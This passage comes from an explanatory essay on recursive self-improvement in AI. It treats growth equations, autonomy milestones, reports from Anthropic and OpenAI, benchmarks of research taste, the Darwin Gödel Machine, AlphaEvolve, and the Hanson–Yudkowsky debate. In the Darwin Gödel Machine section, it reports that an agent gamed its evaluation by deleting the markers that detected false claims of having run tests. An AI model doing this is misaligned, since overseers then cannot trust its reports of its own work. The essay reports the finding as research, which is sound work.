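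Weak links limit acceleration without necessarily preventing it. Suppose a research project consists of ten equally long tasks, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. Progress can then be at most ten times faster. If AI takes over half of the remaining task, the limit rises to twenty times. The amount of acceleration therefore depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks.

Tadepalli estimated this from METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete with 50% reliability. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling would automate about 60% of the research work that people still do. Even counting only the part of this trend that comes from better software, the limit set by human tasks rises more than fast enough for an explosion. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because the same computers also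 have to supply enough AI labour for all the newly automated tasks.

When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range of every input, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The largest source of uncertainty was how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run. An explosion occurred in none of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments. It also assumes that a system that can do a long task can do every shorter one, but the hardest part of a job may be a task that takes only a minute, such as deciding which matrix to invert.

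Cunningham and colleagues estimated the feedback directly. They put r at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs were both roughly tripling each year. At that value, the loop would sustain its own acceleration if one extra point on a general index of AI capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% for recent models, based on engineers' reports of their own speed-ups, which are probably exaggerated. In the formula above, f is therefore about 0.6 at most, and it appears to be rising.

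### Loops through the rest of the economy

We have so far assumed a fixed stock of computers. In practice, an AI company that sells a better model can use the revenue to buy more chips and train the next model on them. Chip designers can use AI to design better chips, and chip factories can produce machinery for more factories.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second kind of feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none of them could do so alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software loop has a strength of 0.6, revenue spent on computers for training adds 0.3, and revenue spent on computers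 for experiments adds 0.2. The total is 1.1, above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues describe as simple, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. As in the table above, the infinite growth at the end is a property of the equation, so the useful result is that growth accelerated with so little automation outside software. Bottlenecks did not change the outcome as long as automation spread fast enough.

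Some of the other loops may be stronger than the software loop. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The figure for chip technology fits the high r that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for chips. Chip production can grow by building more factories of an existing type, which depends less on new ideas, so diminishing returns to research matter less. But factories take years to build, whereas a company can start using better software almost at once, so the chip production loop could be slow even if it does accelerate.

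Chip production is also the loop most like ordinary economic growth. Anton Korinek and Philip Trammell distinguish machines that "self-replicate" by automating production from machines that "self-improve" by automating research. They argue that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. If they are right, the loop that speeds up the economy most could be one few people would call self-improvement.

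### Strong loops that run on outside information

The feedback test does not capture the distinction Mahoney cared about most, because the growth equation is the same whether researchers get their ideas by thinking or by looking at the world.

A company that makes self-driving cars records what happens on the road, and its engineers use the recordings to improve the software. Better software sells more cars, which make more recordings. If this loop is strong enough, each improvement comes sooner than the last, and the company passes the feedback test. It fails the external-information test because no program could have computed in advance how drivers behave at a particular junction.

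A loop can also be closed without accelerating, so the two properties are separate. The counter program that satisfies Mahoney's formal definition takes in nothing from outside, but its output rises by only one in each generation. Its percentage gain therefore shrinks every time, and it fails the feedback test. An optimiser that soon runs out of improvements to its own code also fails that test.

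They are not completely unrelated, though, because outside information can be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. Self-training can make up for this in mathematics and programming, but in biology models may have to wait for slow, expensive experiments. A shortage of information would lower r or f in the equation, but the equation would not identify the cause.

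Economic growth can also relieve the shortage. Suppose a certain kind of accident happens once per billion kilometres of driving, and each of the company's cars covers 20,000 kilometres a year. With a thousand cars, the company would wait an average of 50 years to record one, but with a million it would wait less than three weeks.

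## Does AI that does AI research count as recursive self-improvement?

Whether people or machines supply the research effort makes no difference in the growth equation, but many people who work in AI think it matters most. Under the autonomy test, AI development becomes recursive self-improvement when AI systems can do it without people.

### What "without people" means

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says that no AI system could do this yet. A few days later, in *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) called this the "maximalist" version of RSI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw suggestive but inconclusive evidence that the "prosaic" version, a compounding rise in an AI laboratory's productivity, had begun at Anthropic.

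Clark's *Import AI 455* (2026) puts the probability of AI development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of full automation by then at slightly below 30%, nearly double its author's previous estimate. (Cunningham's list of definitions dates Clark's newsletter to May 2025, but it came out on 4 May 2026 and discusses results from the month before.)

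"Without people" can mean several things. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence in April 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra imagined removing everyone who works in an industry and asked what would happen to its output. In farming it would fall to zero, because tractors don't drive themselves out to the fields and decide what to plant. Cotra named three milestones:

- **Adequacy**: the machines can produce something on their own, however little.
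- **Parity**: removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy**: removing the people would increase output.

Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of progress a year. Its staff could make 40 without AI, and its AI systems could make none without staff. The AI is very useful but not adequate. It would be adequate if it could make even one unit alone. It would reach parity if it could make 50 alone and the staff could make only 30, and supremacy if it could make more than 100 alone.

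Cotra thought AI systems were probably not yet adequate at AI research, because a company run by agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) would get hopelessly stuck within weeks. But she would not have been shocked if they already were. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

Yampolskiy drew a similar distinction in 2015. In direct RSI, the system makes all the modifications itself. In indirect RSI, several AI systems work together, or AI systems work with human scientists. He thought a limited human–AI version was already under way, since scientists were using steadily better software tools to build better AI. But he wrote that this was not really self-improvement, because the scientists stayed the same. That objection fails if the "self" is the whole company, including its tools.

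The software developer Willison (2026) defines recursive self-improvement much more loosely, as "when AI systems help train their successors". Models have done that for years by filtering and labelling training data.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the line count almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company suspects is also somewhat high.

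Claude did best when someone else had set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would speed up far less.

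In another experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two researchers closed 23% of it in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

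Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore shows that Claude can often catch a mistake, but doesn't show that it has better judgement than the staff.

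OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar situation in August 2026. For every eight-hour day worked by its research staff, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 days. That figure measures running time, and a day of agent time is not necessarily equivalent to a day of human work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still required someone to step in at least once. Staff rarely used agents for high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028.

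On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into RSI. He did not publish those results. Lermen (2026) reminds readers that such forecasts come from commercial laboratories.

### Can AI tell which experiments are worth running?

If agents can write code and run experiments, the work that remains is deciding what to try and what to conclude. Researchers call this ability "taste". Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured the part of it that comes after someone has chosen the problem:

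1. A model receives one of eight AI research problems, which cover areas such as selecting training data and training language models.
2. The model describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result, so programming skill does not affect the comparison.
3. The first model studies the report and proposes another experiment. It continues until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed.
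4. At least two human experts attempt each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt sets the standard. There were 24 experts in all.

If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months over the whole period. Models have become much faster at matching a good human result, but their lead over it is growing less quickly.

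Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to sort 540 submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the scientific literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. They tuned a known method in 20% of their submissions, combined known methods in 72%, and modified a method in 8%. The results therefore don't show that AI can only recombine existing ideas. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the problems may not have needed it.

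For two models, the researchers repeated four of the tasks without revealing how they would score the work. The multipliers fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Both models built their own tests instead. The older model mostly built its tests from its own training data, and those tests often predicted the real score badly. Mahoney's second condition, that the improver must know its goal and be able to check its progress, therefore matters in practice, because a model that has to work out what "better" means gets less from the same computing power.

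Choosing which problem to research is harder to test, because nobody finds out how the rejected projects would have gone. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) avoids this difficulty by asking models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals and judging their choices against experts' ratings.

Experts' ratings are an imperfect standard because, as *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) points out, judgements of an idea often reverse once someone has tried it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compared models' proposals with the directions that human researchers later took. Among the ideas that did not match those directions, experts who did not know the source rated the AI's as less feasible and less likely to succeed than people's. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that models may improve more slowly at choosing problems than at running experiments, in which case forecasts based on TasteVal would overstate the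 pace of progress.

### Agents that correct other models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that ran a complete research cycle. Each team of five agents tried to correct one fault in a small language model, such as deception or flattery of the user. The agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. They shared their results and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours.

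Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods, covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. In a fairer comparison, the agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups of runs did about equally well.

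Outside information still seemed to help. In single runs on flattery, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with the survey of earlier research and 20.7% without it. Removing their internet access, however, made no detectable difference.

The agents in these experiments improved other models, not themselves, but one further trial came closer to self-improvement. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training. Unlike in Good's argument, the more capable model already existed, and Sonnet 5 only improved its behaviour.

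### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the change will help. Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their program improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that tells the model what to do and gives it tools. At first the agent could do little more than run commands and edit files. The process then repeats these steps:

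1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and those with few offspring.
2. A language model reads a record of how the parent failed at a task and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on programming problems. If the agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

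After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, with problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them.

Because fixing bugs and editing an agent both involve programming, an agent that gets better at one should get better at the other. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the original agent make all the changes. The best score was then only 39%, so the improved agents do seem to have been better at making improvements. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each agent built only on the latest version, the score reached just 23%.

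The language model inside the agent, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents never changed. The fixed rules did not always prevent cheating. In one experiment, the researchers asked for an agent that would stop falsely claiming to have run tests. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a similar process to improve algorithms instead of agents. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then gives earlier programs and their scores to Gemini, Google's language model, which suggests changes. AlphaEvolve runs the changed programs, scores them, and stores the promising ones for later rounds.

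AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

One of AlphaEvolve's results made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini, it had helped to build its own successor. This feedback was weak, because even if every generation cut the next one's training time by 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve it. During a run, the Gemini models and the evaluator stay fixed, so AlphaEvolve gets better at inventing algorithms only by having better examples to work from.

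### When is an experiment only a computation?

Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. A surprising result is external information only if nobody could have computed it from the information already available, so these surprises don't by themselves show that AI research always needs external information.

Suppose a company has a trillion words of text on its computers and wants to know whether a new network design learns better than the old one. It trains both on most of the text and tests them on the rest. The text, the two designs and the random starting weights were all on the computers before the run. Another company with exact copies would get the same result, apart from small rounding differences between chips. The training run is therefore a very long computation, like finding the trillionth digit of π, and a sealed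 system could do it.

Now suppose the company wants to know whether people prefer short answers or long ones. It gives short answers to 5,000 users and long answers to another 5,000. The next day, 58% of the first group and 52% of the second come back. A good model might have predicted that short answers would win, but the company had to observe its users to find out whether the prediction was right. That observation brought in external information about what 10,000 people did that day.

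Whether using data counts as computation or observation depends on whether the data existed when the process started. If a company already has a million user ratings at that point, training a model to predict them is computation, but collecting another rating is observation. Similarly, the number of steps a program takes can be computed from its code, but the time those steps take on a new chip has to be measured, unless the company has an exact simulation of the chip.

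Jaffe and Sherburn provide some evidence that thought can replace training runs, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use computing power to get it. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of the experiments and earlier results. The best predictions were about halfway in accuracy between a naive guess (that the score would be the same as last time) and the limit set by random variation.

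The distinction between training runs and user studies matters for a company cut off from the outside world, which could go on training models but could not find out what its users wanted this year. It may seem unimportant to a company with too few chips, because both take time and can disappoint.

### What comes from outside, and which tests the cases pass

| Case | Who sets the goal? | What checks the results? | What else comes from outside? |
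|---|---|---|---|
| Research at Anthropic and OpenAI | Staff | Benchmarks, staff and users | User data, new chips, published research |
| TasteVal | The benchmark's designers | Data held back from the model | Web pages, the second model, a chip |
| Automated alignment researchers | The human researchers | Safety benchmarks and automated audits | Published research, the models to correct, chips |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The human researchers | Programming benchmarks | A language model that other people trained |
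| AlphaEvolve | The user | The user's evaluator | Gemini, chips, and records of past jobs for the scheduling rule |

Most of the benchmarks in this table existed before the process began, so they add no external information if we count them as part of the system, as with Python in Absolute Zero. The same applies to the language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine, but only if the machine has its own copy instead of querying a model on another company's computers.

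The next table leaves out TasteVal because it measures an ability and is not a self-improving process. The table adds AlphaZero and an imaginary company in which AI does all the work.

| Case | External-information test | Level test | Feedback test | Autonomy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | No | No | No, because it cannot design a successor |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Only if it includes the language model and benchmarks | Yes for the agent, no for the rules of selection | Not shown | No, because people trained its language model |
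| AlphaEvolve | Only if it includes Gemini and the evaluator | Slightly, through Gemini's training | No | No |
| Automated alignment researchers | No | Only if a corrected model does the next round of research | Not tested | No |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Yes, because AI changes how they build AI | Probably not yet, on the estimates of r and f | No |
| Company run entirely by AI | No, if it learns from users or measures new chips | Yes | Depends on how fast ideas get harder to find | Yes |

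Mahoney's test and the autonomy test give opposite results for AlphaZero and the imaginary company. AlphaZero needs no outside information but can only play board games. Because the company keeps learning from the world, Mahoney would have to classify it with education and economic growth, even though it needs no people. That classification would reassure few people who worry about an intelligence explosion.

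### Self-improvement or tool use?

People who say that RSI has begun usually mean the prosaic version. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in its systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. But the article argues that agents that respond to engineers' requests are a long way from agents that manage the whole enterprise. It quotes several sceptics, including Matthew Barnett, who pointed to shortages of data and computing power. Scientific American reported that the computer scientist Mark Riedl said the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". It also quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who expected AI to keep progressing but saw no sign of a major shift.

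Using AI to do AI research can be seen as tool use, because engineers have always used their latest products to build the next ones. Programmers, for example, use old compilers (programs that translate code for a computer to run) to write new ones. Claude contributes much more of the code at Anthropic than any compiler does, but a person still decides what the code is for.

Anthropic replies that choosing the direction is a small part of the work, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people still had to choose directions, and this takes 5% of researchers' time, research could still go up to 20 times faster. A company that worked this way would fail the autonomy test but still change the world very quickly.

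Agents could also pass the weakest form of the autonomy test while doing research very slowly. If they could make one unit of progress a year where the company now makes 100, they would be adequate in Cotra's sense. Cotra expects that nobody will notice when agents reach this point, because no company would hand its research over to agents that could only just do it.

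## Does the history of life and civilisation tell us how fast AI could improve itself?

The past growth of economies and cultures is evidence of how fast AI could improve itself if recursive self-improvement (RSI) continues the same process, but it may be a poor guide if RSI is a new kind of process. Yudkowsky compared extrapolating from history to predicting how a bird would fly outside the atmosphere. He and Hanson argued about this for weeks in late 2008, and forecasters were still divided over it in November 2026.

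### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming therefore made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. If a new technology caused a third jump of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

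Growth that follows the historical pattern could therefore still be fast. An economy that doubled every three months would be 16 times larger after a year. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about who would grow than about how fast. Hanson argued that bursts in which tools improve one another usually run out quickly. He counted "no more than three" in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. When farming and industry arrived, knowledge leaked to competitors, so no single group kept all the gains. He expected AI to spread in much the same way.

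The evidence for a third jump is thin, because three eras provide only two jumps, and the figure for hunting depends on rough estimates of prehistoric populations. The same history also fits a smooth curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts that the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that growth over the last million years was roughly proportional to population. More people had more ideas, and those ideas supported still more people.

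A curve of that kind reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was a little over 8 billion, because growth had peaked in the late 1960s and then slowed. The curve had described the past well, but it failed because people began to have fewer children.

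### Yudkowsky's case for a break

Yudkowsky thought Hanson had chosen the wrong precedents. He considered farming "too low a standard" and was more interested in the first life and the first human brains, which took over the world without sharing their gains with competitors.

Hanson replied that people can describe anything new either as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, so the question is which abstractions to trust. He wanted ones that had already worked in many cases where people could check them, such as economists' models of innovation, a view he summed up in the post title "Test Near, Apply Far". Yudkowsky answered that a short historical record fits many abstractions equally well. He argued that if an abstraction is too coarse to describe the new feedback loop, its success in cases without that loop is little evidence that it will work in cases with it.

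His own argument had three steps:

1. Earlier processes left the mechanism of improvement almost unchanged. (This is the level test.)
2. Even so, they did not grind to a halt. Evolution did not need vastly more time to get from our chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans than it had needed for earlier steps, and engineers with ordinary brains kept doubling the density of computer chips.
3. If the products now improve the mechanism too, progress "should either flatline or blow up", in words that LessWrong's wiki quotes. Anything in between would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

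Yudkowsky argued for the first step at length, and it is roughly right, although sex and reading are exceptions. There is also evidence for the second, but it depends on how one measures progress. The third is an intuition about what happens when someone folds a complicated chain of equations in on itself, and he did not write down the equations.

### Does a self-improving process have to flatline or blow up?

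The growth equation that economists use for AI research partly supports him, because growth stays exponential only if r is exactly 1 and otherwise speeds up or slows down. But technology keeps improving even when growth slows. If r is 0.7, for example, and the first doubling takes a year, technology improves 32-fold in about eight years.

That equation also allows only certain kinds of acceleration. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that others are possible. For example, if a technology's growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of its level, the rate doubles when the level rises from 10 to 100, and doubles again when the level reaches 10,000. Growth keeps speeding up forever but never becomes infinite.

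Ord's more important point is about the generation time, his term for how long it takes to go once around the loop. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined computers doing the research needed to double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Suppose, though, that nobody can design and build a new generation of chips in less than a month. After five doublings the generation time stops shrinking, and from then on speed doubles once a month. That is still very fast, more than 4,000-fold a year, but it is ordinary exponential growth.

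Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. Since it probably can't fall that fast, he expects AI progress to start at a human pace, speed up as machines take over, continue for a while at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off. The steady middle stage doesn't require a finely tuned law of diminishing returns. This course falls short of a true explosion, but it could still be dangerous, because a single, permanent tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into each year.

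### Goetz's objection

Phil Goetz, a reader of Yudkowsky's posts, called the claim that self-improvement would "flatline or blow up" the most important and controversial one in the argument, and asked for better support. He argued that knowledge compounds only when people keep applying it to new subjects. Someone who keeps studying one subject, such as how to cure cancer or make faster chips, gets logarithmic returns, so each further step of the same size takes several times as much work as the one before. An AI that kept studying how to improve itself would therefore soon gain very little for its effort.

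Another reader, Michael Vassar, pointed out that chips are a poor example. Output measured in components per chip had grown faster than the resources that went into it. The same progress is slow when measured by how many moves ahead a chess program can look, because each extra move multiplies the number of positions to examine. Ord makes the same point about Elo ratings, which measure chess strength by the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so linear progress in Elo points is exponential progress in odds. Returns can therefore appear logarithmic simply because of the scale used to measure them.

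Goetz also treats AI research as a single subject, but the field draws on chip design, statistics, data collection and software engineering, and a discovery in one can make new work possible in another. Still, he was right that Yudkowsky had assumed strong returns to self-improvement without showing that they would last.

Goetz also suspected that negative feedback, in which growth sets off something that restrains it, would keep the process in check. Yudkowsky challenged him to name an example other than diminishing returns, then offered one himself from human economies, in which governments and bureaucracies expand when times are good and get in the way. But Yudkowsky thought this came from human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and asked why an AI wouldn't "just stomp on the mechanism".

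That question assumes an AI that is already capable enough to find the obstacle and remove it. Some obstacles also come from complexity rather than bureaucracy. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. If engineers have to check every pair, a system that grows tenfold needs 110 times as much testing. Good design reduces the problem, and other readers in 2008 noted that engineers can replace the parts of a telephone switch while it is running, but the problem rarely disappears. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is already improving AI but expects friction and growing complexity to prevent a fast takeoff.

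### Human evolution as a precedent

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but only humans have been to the Moon. Many people have taken this as a warning that AI could also make a sudden leap after a modest change. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares called such a leap a "sharp left turn" and feared that an AI's good behaviour would fail to keep up with its abilities.

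Quintin Pope, also an AI researcher, replied in a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He attributes the human leap to cumulative culture. In his account, almost everything that animals learned had been lost, because genes pass on only a general design for a brain. Cumulative culture ended that loss, and progress sped up enormously.

An AI company would be in evolution's position if it trained each model for months, erased everything the model had learned, and kept only a slightly adjusted training program. If the company did this for years and then began saving its models, it would see a sudden leap. Real companies have always saved their models and trained them on much of what humanity has written down. They already have the advantage that made human progress so abrupt, so Pope saw no reason to expect a similar leap. He did not rule out fast progress by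 other routes, such as AI systems that do AI research.

This is a strong objection to using human evolution as a simple analogy, but AI also wastes some of what it learns. A language model's weights normally don't change during use, so what one copy works out for a user is lost to the others unless someone collects it for training. A method that let millions of copies pool their experience might produce a smaller version of the same leap.

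Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied to Pope in 2023 that nobody understands the early history of culture well enough to draw such firm conclusions. The oldest known stone tools are around three million years old, so human ancestors may have been teaching each other long before progress became fast.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gave a different reply in a January 2025 review of the dispute. Pope had explained how people receive knowledge that others have discovered, but Byrnes asked how anyone discovered it in the first place. Nobody taught humanity language, mathematics or rocketry, so people had to develop them by producing new ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Training on human writing gives a model the results of that process, but not necessarily the ability to carry it out. An AI that gained this ability could repeat something like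 human history at the speed of a computer.

Pope and Byrnes disagree partly because they define the "self" differently. Pope means an individual, who receives culture from outside as AI models already do, while Byrnes means humanity as a whole. In June 2025, Byrnes went further and predicted that an undiscovered learning algorithm, more like the brain's, could go from unimpressive to superintelligent with little extra research. That prediction is much harder to check than his objection to Pope.

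Human evolution is also a single case, and not a randomly chosen one, since only a species that had made the leap to human-level intelligence could discuss it. Goetz raised this in 2008, suggesting that conditions might have favoured intelligence only temporarily. Vassar replied that such luck should have sped up every stage of our history, not just the last.

### Logarithmic returns again

In August 2026, Dearnaley's *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* revived Goetz's idea with numbers. The argument starts from effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency), which has grown about tenfold a year. A typical AI benchmark goes from very hard to nearly solved over one tenfold rise. In human intelligence tests, a typical question goes from very hard to easy over about 50 IQ points. Dearnaley therefore equates a tenfold rise in effective compute with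 roughly 50 IQ points, and gives a range of 25 to 100.

On this scale, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases. Better chips might provide about five of these before reaching a physical limit on heat, and better algorithms perhaps another five. Dearnaley concludes that AI in the early 2030s might have an IQ of 300 to 500, unless RSI greatly speeds up progress.

One reader objected that benchmarks look this way because people design them to. Nobody publishes a test that models have already mastered, and designers choose a range of difficulty that will keep the test useful for a while. Dearnaley answered that a logarithmic scale gives the simplest description of the results. The objection still seems right about the higher figures, since nobody has an IQ of 300 to show what that number means.

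Even if the scale is right, we can't use it alone to predict how fast a self-improving system would progress, because that also depends on how much each gain in intelligence speeds up research. The table assumes that every tenfold rise adds 50 points and that the first one takes 12 months.

| Tenfold rise | Months if intelligence doesn't affect research speed | Months if each gain adds the same amount of speed | Months if each gain doubles the speed |
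|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 3rd | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 4th | 12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5th | 12 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Total | 60 | 27.4 | 23.25 |

Returns are logarithmic in every column, but intelligence grows steadily in the second, accelerates without ever becoming infinite in the third, and would reach infinity within 24 months in the last if nothing stopped it. Goetz and Dearnaley are therefore right that logarithmic returns make an explosion harder, but such returns don't rule one out.

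Estimates of how much AI can still improve also differ. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median estimate of about six tenfold increases in effective compute from software alone in the first year of automated AI research, which is more than Dearnaley expects from better algorithms in total. If all six went into raising intelligence rather than running more or faster copies, they would add about 300 points on Dearnaley's scale.

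### The forecasts of November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses AI's recent progress in mathematics as a precedent, rather than evolution or the industrial revolution. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that models failed at four-digit addition in 2023 and solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours in 2026. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

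The mathematics results also bear on Byrnes's question, because they show that AI systems can discover things nobody knew. They do so most readily where a proof or counterexample settles whether an idea is good, so the systems don't have to judge that themselves. Patel accepts that there is little sign of AI asking profound new questions, but thinks AI research needs this less than mathematics does. Companies mainly want to know which changes make training more efficient, and they can measure that.

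A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a good measure is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also describes a study, with the student Jerry Han, of training methods from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better network designs, and the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter and generate it. AI systems could do this kind of work without learning anything new about the world.

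Other kinds of data do require outside knowledge. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that hires experts in fields such as finance to design realistic tasks and marking schemes, which AI companies use to train their models. If progress depends mostly on these experts, it can move only as fast as companies can collect their knowledge, unless AI learns to do without them.

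Patel then hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation of work is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%, and thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, another AI safety researcher, sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

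Erdil says the main disagreement is over the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving with a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of data from outside. This is close to the first condition in Mahoney's definition of RSI. Erdil doubts that such a nearly closed system would improve very far before it ran out of gains.

| Forecaster | Expectation | Main precedent or evidence | View of RSI |
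|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | An economy that doubles in weeks or months, with gains spread widely | Past jumps in economic growth | More of the same |
| Yudkowsky | One system stalls or explodes | The first life and human brains | New, because it changes its own mechanism |
| Dearnaley | An IQ of 300 to 500 in the early 2030s, without a large speed-up | Benchmarks and intelligence tests | A possible speed-up of a logarithmic trend |
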